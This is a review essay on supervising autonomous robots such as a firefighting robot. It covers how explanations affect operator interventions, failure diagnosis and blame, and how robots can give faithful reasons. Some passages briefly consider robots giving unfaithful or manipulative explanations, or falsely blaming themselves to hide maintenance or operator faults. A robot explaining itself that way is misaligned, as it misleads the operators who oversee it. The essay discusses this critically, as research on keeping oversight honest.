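| | Operator takes the decision back | Operator leaves it |
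| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision is morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| Decision is not morally sensitive | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The scheme also works for ordinary errors, if the first row covers the robot's wrong decisions and the second its right ones.

The hit rate is the share of cases needing an intervention in which the operator intervened, H/(H + M), where H is the number of hits and M is the number of misses. The true discovery rate is the share of interventions that were necessary, H/(H + F), where F is the number of false alarms.

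Suppose a robot keeps 100 decisions, and 20 of them need an intervention. Two invented explanations might give these results:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hits | 8 | 14 |
| Misses | 12 | 6 |
| False alarms | 4 | 14 |
| Correct rejections | 76 | 66 |
| Hit rate | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| True discovery rate | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With explanation B, operators catch six more of the decisions that matter and needlessly take back ten more of the others. B is therefore the better choice if a miss does more than 10/6, or about 1.7, times as much harm as a false alarm. In a fire, a miss could kill someone and a false alarm may cause only a minute's delay, so B looks better. In a warehouse, B could easily be the worse choice.

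But B has hardly made the operators better judges. Signal detection theory measures that separately, as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where the false alarm rate is the share of harmless decisions that the operator took back, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For A this gives z(0.40) − z(0.05) = 1.39, and for B it gives z(0.70) − z(0.175) = 1.46. Operators with explanation B can distinguish the two kinds of decision only slightly better. Mostly they are readier to step in, and a designer might have achieved the same by telling them to intervene more often.

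Verhagen and colleagues discussed these measures with five experts on meaningful human control, from engineering, law, human factors and computer science. Two of them argued that the hit rate matters for control and the true discovery rate does not. An operator who steps in needlessly is still alert and still holds the responsibility, whereas a miss leaves a moral decision with a machine that misjudged it. (The researchers had prompted this with a deliberately provocative statement, and two people in one focus group are hardly a consensus.)

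False alarms are still a problem, because an operator busy with a harmless decision may miss the next serious one, or may replace the robot's choice with a worse one. Verhagen and colleagues include both rates in their proposed evaluation method.

The experts also wanted to know why an operator missed something. An overloaded operator probably needs fewer messages from the robot, while an inexperienced one who does not recognise a sensitive decision needs training. Two operators with the same hit rate of 0.40 could therefore need opposite changes to their screens.

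### What the robot is doing, why, and what it expects

Much of the research on what to put on those screens uses a model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model has a matching level of information for each:

1. What the robot is doing and trying to achieve.
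2. Why it is doing that, including the constraints it took into account.
3. What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is.

In the burning building, the first level would be that the robot is keeping firefighters out, the second that the heat is above the safe limit, and the third that the victim may die before the fire is out. The second level is close to a reason explanation. The third resembles a consequence explanation, but it may cover only the robot's own plan.

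Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent, which proposed two plans and recommended one, though not always the better one. They saw the first level alone, the first two, or all three. When participants saw more levels, they more often accepted the recommendation when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, and their workload did not rise.

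In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) review several other experiments with similar results. They report that the studies broadly agree that people perform better and trust the agent more when it shares more of its reasoning, without extra workload. They also point out that the agent in all of these studies was an assistant. Someone choosing between two plans already has to make a decision, but an operator on the loop first has to notice that one is needed.

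These experiments also can't show whether reasons or forecasts help more. Mercado and colleagues added each level to the previous ones, so nobody saw the agent's forecast without its reasoning.

More information does not always help. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues studied complacency, which means accepting an agent's suggestions without checking them properly. Participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes, some of them bad. People who could see the agent's reasoning were less complacent than those who could not, but complacency rose again when the researchers also displayed how recent the agent's information was. They thought the extra detail was ambiguous, so people had more to interpret and no clear way to use it. A fire robot that reports "heat reading four minutes old" could cause the same problem unless the operator knows how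 fast the heat can change.

### Forecasts against evidence

*Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, by Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, comes closest to comparing reasons and consequences directly. In its online experiment, 91 people dug for treasure in a maze while simulated drones searched it with unreliable sensors and suggested where to go next. When the suggestion changed sharply, four of the five groups also received a justification.

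Two groups received a forecast. One was told how many treasures the new path would yield compared with the old one, and the other was told how many moves it would take to find the next treasure. Two more groups received the evidence behind the change, which was the probability of treasure at the old and new targets. One of these also received a map of the probabilities everywhere else. The fifth group received only the suggestion.

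| | Forecast | Evidence | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves that followed the suggestion | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| The same, when the suggestion had changed sharply | 56% | 45% | 49% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move after a sharp change | 1.70 | 2.93 | 1.85 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

People given forecasts followed the drones' suggestions more often and decided faster than people given evidence, yet they trusted the system less. The drones were good at the task, so participants who followed their suggestions more often found more treasure (r = 0.77).

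If the drones had given bad advice, the forecasts would probably have done harm. Luebbers and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that people could come to depend on a poor adviser. They recommend forecasts where the robot is more competent than the person or time is very short, and evidence where the person has expertise the robot lacks. This seems sensible, but they didn't test it with a robot that gave bad advice.

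The result also seems to conflict with the 2025 firefighting experiment, in which consequence explanations led people to overrule the robot more. This is probably because the messages had different content. The treasure forecast was a number that favoured the drones' suggestion and showed no drawbacks, while the firefighting messages described possible harm under both options and recommended neither. If so, whether explaining consequences makes people intervene more depends on which consequences the designer chooses to show.

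The evidence in this comparison was also imperfect, because it was a pair of probabilities, which is much simpler than the weighed reasons for and against that Baum and colleagues want. No experiment described here has compared weighed reasons of that kind with a full consequence explanation.

Luebbers and colleagues also worked out when to explain. Their system justifies a suggestion only if the value of doing so exceeds the cost of interrupting. The value is

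V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

where D is the gap between the reward the system expects from its suggestion and the reward the person expects from their own plan. T measures how far the suggested path departs from the one the person had in mind, with nearby differences counting more. The designer sets the other four numbers. The system cannot see what the person is thinking, so it assumes they still have the last suggestion in mind.

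Ten graduate students in robotics and related fields watched recorded games and rated how useful a justification was at each point. Justifications timed to surprises scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the same number at regular intervals and 2.3 for one every turn. The sample is small, but explaining surprises is an attractive approach for an operator who already has too much to read.

It has a drawback for supervision, though, because the operator gets no explanation when they agree with the robot, and both may be wrong. If the operator has been reading the same faulty heat sensor as the robot, keeping the crew out will look like the obvious choice, and nothing will prompt the operator to check it.

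### Finding out what went wrong

Once operators know that something is wrong, they still have to find out what it is, and the evidence that explanations help is better for this step. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, simulated a household robot that had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. In each failure, one of six faults stopped the robot. Seventy non-experts first diagnosed six failures unaided, then another twelve with the kind of explanation assigned to their group.

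One group read only which action had failed, for example "Robot could not find the object". Three other groups also read the cause (the object was hidden from view), the last step the robot had completed, or both. A fifth group received no explanation.

People who learned the cause of a failure diagnosed it better than those who learned only which action had failed, and chose better remedies than those given no explanation. Das and colleagues recommend giving both the cause and the recent history, which helped most clearly with internal faults that people could not see. Each group had only 13 to 15 people, so it is hard to be sure how much the history adds.

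They also trained a model to write such explanations. In an office it had not seen in training, ten versions of the model matched the correct text exactly about 82% of the time on average. In a second study with 41 people, the best version's explanations helped about as much as handwritten ones. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because the researchers had picked the best version by its score on the same office scenes they then used in the study.

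Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, tested the same idea with a remote inspection robot and analysed 238 sets of responses. Participants watched a video, said what had happened and how confident they were, then read an explanation and answered again. Asking twice makes it easier to separate the explanation's effect from what people could see for themselves.

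Explanations that included the cause, such as low power, made people more accurate. When the robot only recounted its steps, saying it had set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue, people became more confident, but their accuracy did not improve and may have fallen slightly. A detailed message that omits the cause could therefore be worse than a short one, because an operator who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis will probably stop looking for the right one.

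A message can mislead even when it is true. In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues showed 186 people videos of a robot fetching a screw for a gearbox kit. In the simplest version, the robot announced only that it could not complete its task. In the second, it named the failed step after the failure. In the third, it checked its assumptions as it worked and gave the cause before attempting the step that would have failed. The table shows how many people identified the right cause.

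| What had gone wrong | No explanation | Failed step, afterwards | Cause, in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray for the screw was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

When the bin was empty, the second version of the robot reported that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. Of the people who heard this, 52% wrongly concluded that the bin held screws the robot had failed to see, compared with 5% of those who received no explanation. Someone acting on the message might have wasted time adjusting the camera instead of refilling the bin. People who received this kind of message were also more confident in their diagnoses than people who received no explanation.

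LeMasurier and colleagues recommend the third version, which 127 of the 186 participants preferred. However, it both came earlier than the second version and gave the cause. Das and colleagues' results suggest that the cause would have helped even after the failure. An early warning should still help an operator on the loop act before any damage is done, but these participants only watched videos and could not intervene.

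In all three studies, people knew or could see that the robot had failed. The fire robot in the burning building would keep the crew out instead of stopping to ask for help, and it might be wrong without any visible sign. These studies are a good reason to tell the operator the cause of a known problem, but they don't show whether an explanation would make an unsuspecting operator notice one.

### Where the operator looks

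Operators have to be looking at the robot to notice a problem, and an explanation could give them a reason to look away. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, tested this with 60 people who watched a small robot cross a large map while playing the video game Snake. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a forbidden kind of square, such as water. Half also learned that the robot's program was meant to avoid those squares.

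On the first two of three maps, people with this explanation pressed more keys in the game and lost less often, which suggests they were paying less attention to the robot. This difference disappeared by the third map. The evidence is weak because, although the overall pattern was statistically significant, the comparisons for each map were not.

They reported the robot's errors as quickly as everyone else, so looking away did no measurable harm. But each crossing took only about a minute and contained at most one error, which nearly everyone caught. In a long shift with rare errors, the same explanation might do more harm, because it told people what the robot was supposed to do, and an operator could easily assume the robot would do it.

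Explanations can also direct attention to the right place. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put people in a driving simulator with a car that sometimes braked by itself. Some drivers heard how the car was acting ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Drivers who heard only how the car was acting drove poorly. Drivers liked the "why" message best and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings about the experience, so a designer who chose the message drivers liked best would not have chosen the safest one.

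"Obstacle ahead" is the car's reason for braking, but it is also information about the road. The drivers Koo and colleagues studied may have benefited from learning about the obstacle, whether or not they cared why the car had braked. The experiment can't settle whether operators need the robot's reasons or only the facts, because it had no group that was given the fact without any link to the car's decision.

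### The smaller experiments at Delft

The same researchers had tested four ways for a robot to communicate before the 2025 firefighting experiment. In their 2022 experiment, 72 people each searched for victims with a simulated robot called RescueBot. One version was silent unless it needed help. Another reported what it was doing, and a third also explained why, for example that a person should pick up a victim because the robot was not allowed to carry critically injured adults. The fourth gave each explanation only once, and sent only the most important messages when time was short.

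Verhagen and colleagues measured reliance as the share of victims that participants found first but left for RescueBot to rescue. People relied more on both explaining versions than on the silent one, and they knew more about what the robot was doing. When participant and robot had to work closely together, people given full explanations answered 71% of questions about the robot correctly, compared with 56% for people with the silent version. People given reports without explanations answered 59% correctly, which was not significantly better than with the silent version.

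The explanations did not measurably increase workload, but they also did not improve the team's overall performance or make people trust the robot more than one that only reported its actions. It is hard to tell whether the extra reliance was good. RescueBot was slow and sometimes needed help, but it did not make mistakes that a person had to catch, so leaving a victim to it was often a sensible way to divide the work. If the robot had sometimes dropped victims, the same reliance could have looked like complacency.

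Three bachelor's theses from 2024 address the question more directly because they measured how often people overruled a firefighting robot. Each compared two groups of 20, one of which saw the usual feature-contribution chart.

Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, added a contrastive explanation, which shows why a robot did one thing rather than another. It listed the changes in the situation that would have made the robot hand over a decision it kept, or keep one it handed over. People who saw it overruled the robot in 1.6% of cases, compared with 6% for people who saw only the chart. Wu suggests that they may have understood the robot better and so agreed with it more. They could equally have become less watchful, and the thesis does not report which interventions were necessary.

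The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). Wu reports a significant increase in trust in the robot's abilities, from 5.4 to 5.8 out of 7, but the published figures match a test for paired measurements, even though the two groups contained different people. Neither result deserves much weight.

Pandeva found no clear effect of general rules on trust and no significant effect on interventions. Some of the rules were probably more confusing than helpful. For example, when the robot handed over one kind of rescue decision, it added that the score is above the limit in 30.77% of such cases. An operator could reasonably conclude that the robot should have kept the decision.

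In *The influence of on-demand explanations on human trust*, Negrilă (2024) let one group open the chart only when they wanted it. This group trusted the robot about as much as people who always saw the chart, and was about as satisfied with its explanations. Negrilă suggests that participants were already content with the ordinary version, and that the charts may have given them too much to take in. Interventions were rare in this experiment too. Negrilă also suggests that the robot should announce what it intends to do, which seems a good idea because people can't easily object to a choice before they know what it is.

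These null results are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. Wu and Pandeva seem to have used the same 20 people as their comparison group, since the two groups have the same mix of ages and genders and the same average gaming experience. If those people happened to be unusually trusting, that would have affected the results of both theses.

The groups were also too small to detect anything but a large effect. With 20 people in each, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. If hit rates varied as much as in the 2025 experiment, that is about 27 percentage points, which would have doubled the average hit rate. An improvement of 15 points would surely matter to a fire brigade, but an experiment would need about 64 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

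## Do explanations move blame onto the robot?

The best evidence so far suggests that explaining a machine's decision does not, by itself, make people blame the machine more. But people do blame robots, and some ways of wording an explanation probably encourage it. Researchers have mostly asked people who read about an accident, and have rarely asked the operator who was supervising the robot.

### How people arrive at blame

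Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, treat blame as the end of a chain of questions. Someone notices that an event has broken a norm, and then asks:

- Did an agent cause it? If not, people may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
- Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
- If so, did the agent have good reasons? Good reasons leave little blame, and bad ones leave a lot.
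- If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so?

Blame requires more justification than anger. People can be angry at the weather, or angry without knowing why, but someone who publicly blames a colleague has to be able to say what the colleague did. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities expect evidence because blaming harms the critic and the community as well as the accused. After an accident with a robot, the robot's own explanation is likely to be part of that evidence.

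Spellman replies in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that blame and judgments about cause may affect each other. An operator who already resents the robot might be quicker to conclude that it caused the accident.

### Two messages about one injury

Suppose the fire robot keeps a decision and sends a crew into a room that is much hotter than the robot's reading, and a firefighter is burned. Here is how the questions afterward might go with two different explanations.

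| Question | "I judged the risk acceptable." | "The heat sensor read 40 degrees too low." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did an agent cause the harm? | Apparently the robot did, by making a judgement | A faulty part did, perhaps because someone neglected it |
| Was it intentional? | Sending the crew in was, though the burns were not | No, nobody meant to send a crew into that heat |
| What decides the blame? | Whether the robot had a good enough reason to take the risk | Who should have caught the fault, and who could have |
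| Who is likely to get it? | The robot, if the risk seems too high | The maker, the brigade, or an operator who had a better reading |

Both explanations could be true of the same rescue, since the robot may have rated the risk acceptable only because its sensor read too low. A designer who chooses between them therefore also influences who looks guilty.

The theory does not imply that every reason attracts blame. "I judged the risk acceptable because the victim had two minutes to live" might reduce blame, because many people would accept that reason. The explanation about the sensor is also available only after someone finds the fault, so during the rescue the realistic alternative to "I judged the risk acceptable" is something like "Heat reading: below the limit".

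Malle and colleagues developed their theory to explain how people blame other people, so applying it to the robot is a prediction. None of the experiments below compared these two messages.

### People do blame machines

*Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (University of Washington, 2012) describes an experiment in which Robovie, a humanoid robot, miscounted people's scores in a scavenger hunt and wrongly denied them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews, 65% said the robot was at least partly to blame. However, these people were harmed by the robot's mistake and were not supervising it.

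People who read about accidents also blame robots, especially autonomous ones. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes an experiment in which 164 people considered workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. Participants usually blamed the human if the human was operating the robot, but they usually blamed the robot if it was autonomous and the human only monitored it, according to NC State University.

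This suggests that outsiders might put little blame on an operator who is on the loop. But *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) summarises the same experiment more cautiously, reporting that the autonomous robot got almost as much blame as the human. In the car experiments by Awad and colleagues, the human on standby got more blame than the machine when both missed a pedestrian.

Robots can also attract more blame than people for giving the same advice. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, recruited 555 people to read about a runaway train in a coal mine. A repairman could let it crash and kill the four miners on board, or divert it to a side rail where it would kill one. He asked a human or robot assistant for an opinion, and readers rated the assistant's blame from 0 to 10.

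| Advice | Human assistant | Robot assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divert the train | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Leave the train alone | 3.4 | 5.3 |

The evidence for a difference was strong for the advice to leave the train alone, but inconclusive for the advice to divert it.

These averages leave out the 38.9% of people in the robot groups who rejected a robot as a meaningful target of blame. If they had all given the robot zero blame, the robots' overall average would have been about 2.4 instead of 4.7, which is below the human assistants' 3.3. The result therefore shows only that robots get more blame than human assistants among people who are willing to blame a robot.

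The researchers did not ask how much blame the repairman deserved. They also excluded readers who split the blame between him and his assistant, even though those were the readers considering whether one person's blame affects another's.

Kneer and Christen (2024) report in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* that other comparisons of humans and machines have had mixed results. In their own experiment, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI system. But people can agree that an act was wrong and still disagree about whom to blame.

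### When the robot explains itself

In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) drew on observations of a hospital delivery robot to test the effects of autonomy and explanation together. Their experiment had four conditions, in which the robot was either more or less autonomous and either did or did not explain its behaviour. Participants judged how much credit and blame they, the other participants and the robot deserved.

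People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and blame, and gave themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot less. Explaining reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

Autonomy shifted blame from people to the robot, while explanations seem to have reduced blame on people without increasing blame on the robot. An explanation can do this by ruling someone out as the cause. For example, if a delivery robot explains that a locked door delayed it, nobody needs to blame the colleague who loaded it. The robot's share of the total blame could still have grown, because people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot less.

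People may not have been right to put more blame on the more autonomous robot. Its autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task, as Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) point out in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*.

### Could explanations shield the maker?

Supporters of explainable AI often hope that explanations will help trace responsibility back to people. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations given after a decision could have the opposite effect:

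1. On an account they take from the philosopher Scanlon, to blame someone is to respond to the reasons behind conduct that falls short of what others expect.
2. A machine that explains its decision appears to give its reasons.
3. People may therefore see the machine as blameworthy, even if it is not a fitting target of blame.

The theory of blame supports the idea that explanations can move blame onto the robot. Giving reasons for an action can make it look intentional. A convincing explanation can also make the robot look capable, so people think it could have prevented the harm.

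This would suit some manufacturers, who could word the explanations to emphasise the machine's role and hide their own. Manufacturers could also emphasise the role of the person affected by the decision. A rejected loan applicant who has learned what to change may seem to control the result, even if the change is impossible. Lima and colleagues add that users may absorb blame that belongs to designers, which would make a fire robot's operator a moral crumple zone.

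Public blame of the robot can matter even though a court can hold the maker liable whatever the public thinks. Lima and colleagues argue that laws which clash with public opinion could discourage people from adopting useful systems. Members of the public also sit on juries, so an explanation that makes the robot look guilty to them could affect the verdict.

Lima and colleagues want designers to consider first whether a system needs explanations, and to prefer models that people can follow directly. The fire robot's sensitivity formula is already such a model. If a system does need explanations, Lima and colleagues say these should not emphasise the machine as the one acting. They also want binding regulation, because a company could use explanations to look responsible and avoid stricter rules.

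#### Testing the argument

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), three of the four researchers then tested how explanations affect blame. They first had 209 people read about software that rejects Taylor, an applicant for a programming job. Some readers saw no explanation. Others saw an explanation from the software, either that Taylor lacked experience or that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Readers rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the software, its developer and the company using it deserved.

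Readers did not blame the software more when it explained itself, even when its reason was sexist, which is evidence against the idea that giving reasons makes software look blameworthy. Differences in the explanation accounted for about 1% of the variation in blame of the software, which was not significant, compared with 17% for the developer and 8% for the company. Readers blamed the developer and the company more when the software gave the sexist reason. They seem to have blamed whoever was responsible for the software having such a reason, rather than the software itself.

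In a second study, 406 people read about a woman with symptoms of a heart attack whom a hospital's software classified as not critical. After waiting eight hours, she either received medication or died. This time, participants blamed the software slightly less when its explanation gave an ordinary medical reason than when it gave a sexist one. They blamed everyone more when she died, and the effect was largest for the hospital.

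Across all three studies, with 1,153 people, simply having an explanation did not affect how much people blamed the machine, its developer or its user. This is evidence against the fear that explanations shield the developer from blame, and equally against the hope that ordinary explanations help people hold the developer responsible.

The result may not carry over to every kind of explanation. The software gave short factual reasons, none of which said it had judged a risk. The groups in the hiring study were large enough to reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The "users" were a company and a hospital, not an individual operator who could take over from the machine.

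#### Blame is not a fixed amount

Whether readers thought a machine could deserve blame mattered more. In the hiring study, 44% of readers mentioned the developer or company when explaining how much they blamed the software. These readers blamed the software less than others, but they did not blame the developer or company more. In the hospital study, similar readers did blame the people involved slightly more.

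In the third study, Lima and colleagues tried and failed to change how autonomous the software seemed. Readers' written answers suggested that their views about blaming machines mattered most. People who thought machines could deserve blame held them as much to blame as the other parties.

Blame of a robot is therefore weak evidence that a person has escaped blame. A reader can hold both fully responsible, or neither.

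### Goals, feelings and choices

Reason explanations often mention the robot's goals and beliefs, and this wording might affect blame even if explaining in general does not. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) proposes that people blame AI systems because they think these systems can have guilty states of mind, such as knowingly taking a risk. A robot that says "I judged the risk acceptable" comes close to describing itself as having knowingly taken one.

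*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* gives some support to this idea. When stories described a robot in terms of mental states, readers held it more morally responsible for bad outcomes than for good ones. When the researchers removed these descriptions and clarified their question about moral responsibility, readers gave the robot more praise for good outcomes and saw these as more intentional than bad ones. The researchers suggest that people assume the best when a story mentions no guilty state of mind. But both the question and the wording had changed, and the descriptions came from the story, not the robot, so this is only indirect evidence about explanations.

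#### A robot that seems to feel

Kawai and colleagues studied people who had just lost money in a game. Each of the 48 participants played ten rounds with a woman, ten with a small robot and ten with a computer. In each round, both players chose either to ask for more money or to give way. If only one asked, that player got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both asked, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither got anything.

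The researchers had falsely told participants that people earned 500 yen on average. The partner asked for more in six rounds and gave way in four, in a random order. Even a participant who asked for more every time would have earned only 4 × 100 − 6 × 10 = 340 yen. Participants then rated how responsible they and their partner were for the poor result.

Kawai and colleagues subtracted the responsibility rating each participant gave themselves from the one they gave their partner. The result did not differ significantly between the three partners. But participants who thought the robot was more able to sense and feel gave it a larger share of the responsibility.

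The researchers did not vary what the robot said, so the link could run the other way. People who were annoyed with the robot may have been more inclined to imagine that it had spiteful feelings. Still, there seems little reason for a fire robot to say it is worried about the crew.

People may blame a robot less if it seems intelligent. The more able to plan and act the robot seemed, the less participants saw it as the cause of their losses. But *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) linked a robot's apparent agency to greater blame for its failures. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how clear the cause is. If the robot has obviously failed, people blame it more when it seems capable, but if the cause is uncertain, they may doubt that such a capable robot was at fault and suspect themselves instead. An operator with an impressive robot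 and no record of its readings could therefore take too much of the blame.

#### The explanations people expect

People might find a robot's explanations strange if designers removed all references to its mind. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots and asked them to write the explanation they would expect from it for each of ten actions. Most of the explanations referred to mental capacities, and the share was higher when the robot looked more human.

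However, the researchers defined "mental" broadly. They included "The fridge was empty", because the robot would have to perceive the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy", because it implies a desire. They did not include an explanation that mentioned the robot's sensors. By this standard, "The room is too hot" is also a mental explanation, although it hardly presents the robot as a person.

People often mentioned perception, desires and thinking, but rarely feelings or a choice between alternatives. So a designer can probably leave out "I was worried" and "I chose" without disappointing many people. The study did not measure blame, and people may expect different explanations from a robot that makes life-and-death decisions than from one that does the laundry.

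Stedtler and Leventi mention research in which people preferred robots that blamed themselves for mistakes over robots that blamed the person or the team. Designers who want people to like a robot may therefore be tempted to have it say "Sorry, that was my fault." This may be polite in a household robot, but in a fire robot it could hide a maintenance failure, and it would be false if the operator had made the mistake.

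### Explaining and justifying

An explanation can be accurate and still leave people thinking that the robot did wrong. Malle and Phillips, in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, distinguish a mere explanation, which gives only the reason for an action, from a justification, which also gives the norms or values that the action upheld. For the fire robot, the difference might look like this:

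- **Explanation:** The robot kept the crew out because the heat was above the safe limit.
- **Justification:** The robot kept the crew out because the heat was above the safe limit, and the brigade puts its firefighters' lives first when a rescue is unlikely to succeed.

In three experiments with 3,596 people, justifications reduced moral disapproval of a robot and restored trust in it more than mere explanations did, even when the observer disagreed with the robot's moral choice. This result fits the theory of blame, in which people blame an intentional act less when the reasons for it are good. It may also help explain why the ordinary explanations in the hiring and hospital stories made so little difference, since they gave a fact about Taylor but no value that could excuse the decision.

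Malle and Phillips conclude that people can blame a robot for one action while still thinking its decisions are generally trustworthy. Changes in trust are therefore a poor measure of blame, since people may blame the robot even when their trust in it is unchanged.

If a justification makes people disapprove less of a decision they disagree with, it could also persuade an operator to leave a decision to the robot when they should take it back. The wording above at least makes clear that the value is the brigade's and not the robot's. Another experiment would be needed to test whether people would then direct their disapproval at the brigade.

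Even explanations that cite principles do not always change people's minds much. Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, asked 348 people why a robot or a human behaved as it did in moral dilemmas, such as whether to cheat in a test at work. They used the answers to write explanations that a humanoid robot then gave for its own morally ambiguous behaviour, first on video and then in person. The explanations had limited effects on how responsible people held the robot. Some people who were uneasy about technology seemed to reject the robot's explanation and prefer their own.

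### What would the operator say?

The table shows how few of these experiments bear on operators.

| Experiment | Who judged | Did the explanation vary? | Blame of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and Hinds | Participants in a task with a robot | Yes | Fell for other participants when the robot explained |
| Lima and colleagues, 2023 | Readers | Yes | Rose when the reason was sexist, otherwise unchanged |
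| Malle and Phillips | Observers | Yes | Results concern the robot |
| Banks and Koban | Viewers, and people in the room with the robot | Yes | Results concern the robot |
| Kawai and colleagues | Players who had lost money | No | Measured relative to the partner's |
| Starr and colleagues | Readers | No, only the advice | Not measured for the repairman |
| Workplace accidents, NC State University | Readers | No, only the robot's autonomy | Lower when the human only monitored the robot |

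Only Kim and Hinds varied the explanation and also asked people to judge themselves alongside the robot. Their experiment is twenty years old, and the effect they report is on how much people blamed other participants, not themselves. The drone experiment did not vary the explanations, although it collected separate ratings from operators. The firefighting experiment varied the explanations but combined the ratings. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied how 628 people divide blame when a human and a machine both act autonomously, rather than when one supervises the other.

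Readers are a poor substitute for operators because they face no consequences. Kawai and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to attribute bad outcomes to causes outside themselves, including when they work with machines. An operator facing an inquiry could use the words "I judged the risk acceptable" to blame the robot, while a reader may barely notice them. Readers also know the outcome, and Stedtler and Leventi note that this makes people overestimate how predictable it was. Readers could therefore judge operators more harshly than operators would judge themselves.

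But operators do not always look for an excuse, as the drone experiment showed with its unavoidable crash.

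## Can a robot give true reasons and sound forecasts?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves or knew the rule behind the robot's behaviour. A robot in a real building has to generate its own explanations. It may give a reason that had nothing to do with its choice, or a wrong forecast, and the operator may be unable to tell.

### Reasons read off a plan

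Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that a robot's explanations must reflect how it actually decides, and that a plausible story made up afterwards is not enough. They are especially critical of robots that appeal to norms without following any. They call it manipulative for a robot that has hurt someone to explain that it was only trying to help when nothing in its software represents helping.

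Their own system works from explicit rules. A simulated robot shops for its owner in a store that sells one pair of glasses and one watch, and it can afford only one of them. It should leave with as many items as possible, but must not leave with anything it hasn't bought, and the second rule has absolute priority. A planner searches for the plan that violates these rules least, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves.

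Suppose the owner asks why the robot did not leave with both items. The software works out the answer in three steps:

1. It checks that the robot really did leave without both.
2. It checks whether leaving with both was possible at all. It was, because the robot could have stolen one.
3. It finds the best plan for leaving with both, which is to buy the watch and steal the glasses, and compares the rules this plan would break with those the robot actually broke.

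The owner then learns that the robot could have left with both, but only by breaking a more important rule. The explanation is accurate because the planner compares plans the same way when it chooses what to do.

The shop is much simpler than a fire, because the robot has complete information about it and each action has one certain result. If a robot at a fire acts on a faulty heat reading, its stated reason is false but still faithful, meaning that the stated reason did produce the action. Correcting the reading should then change the decision. An unfaithful reason is worse. If the screen gives heat as the reason when the robot was reacting to smoke on its camera, the crew could cool the room and the robot would still keep them out.

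*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes how to get faithful reasons from a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that a robot runs through repeatedly. The software turns the tree into a causal model, which records what depends on what, and searches it for changes that would have led to a different decision. In the paper's example, a robot gives someone a memory exercise and ends it after a wrong answer. If a caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence instead, the software answers that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. A language model could answer a wider range of questions, but Love and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees its answers match the tree.

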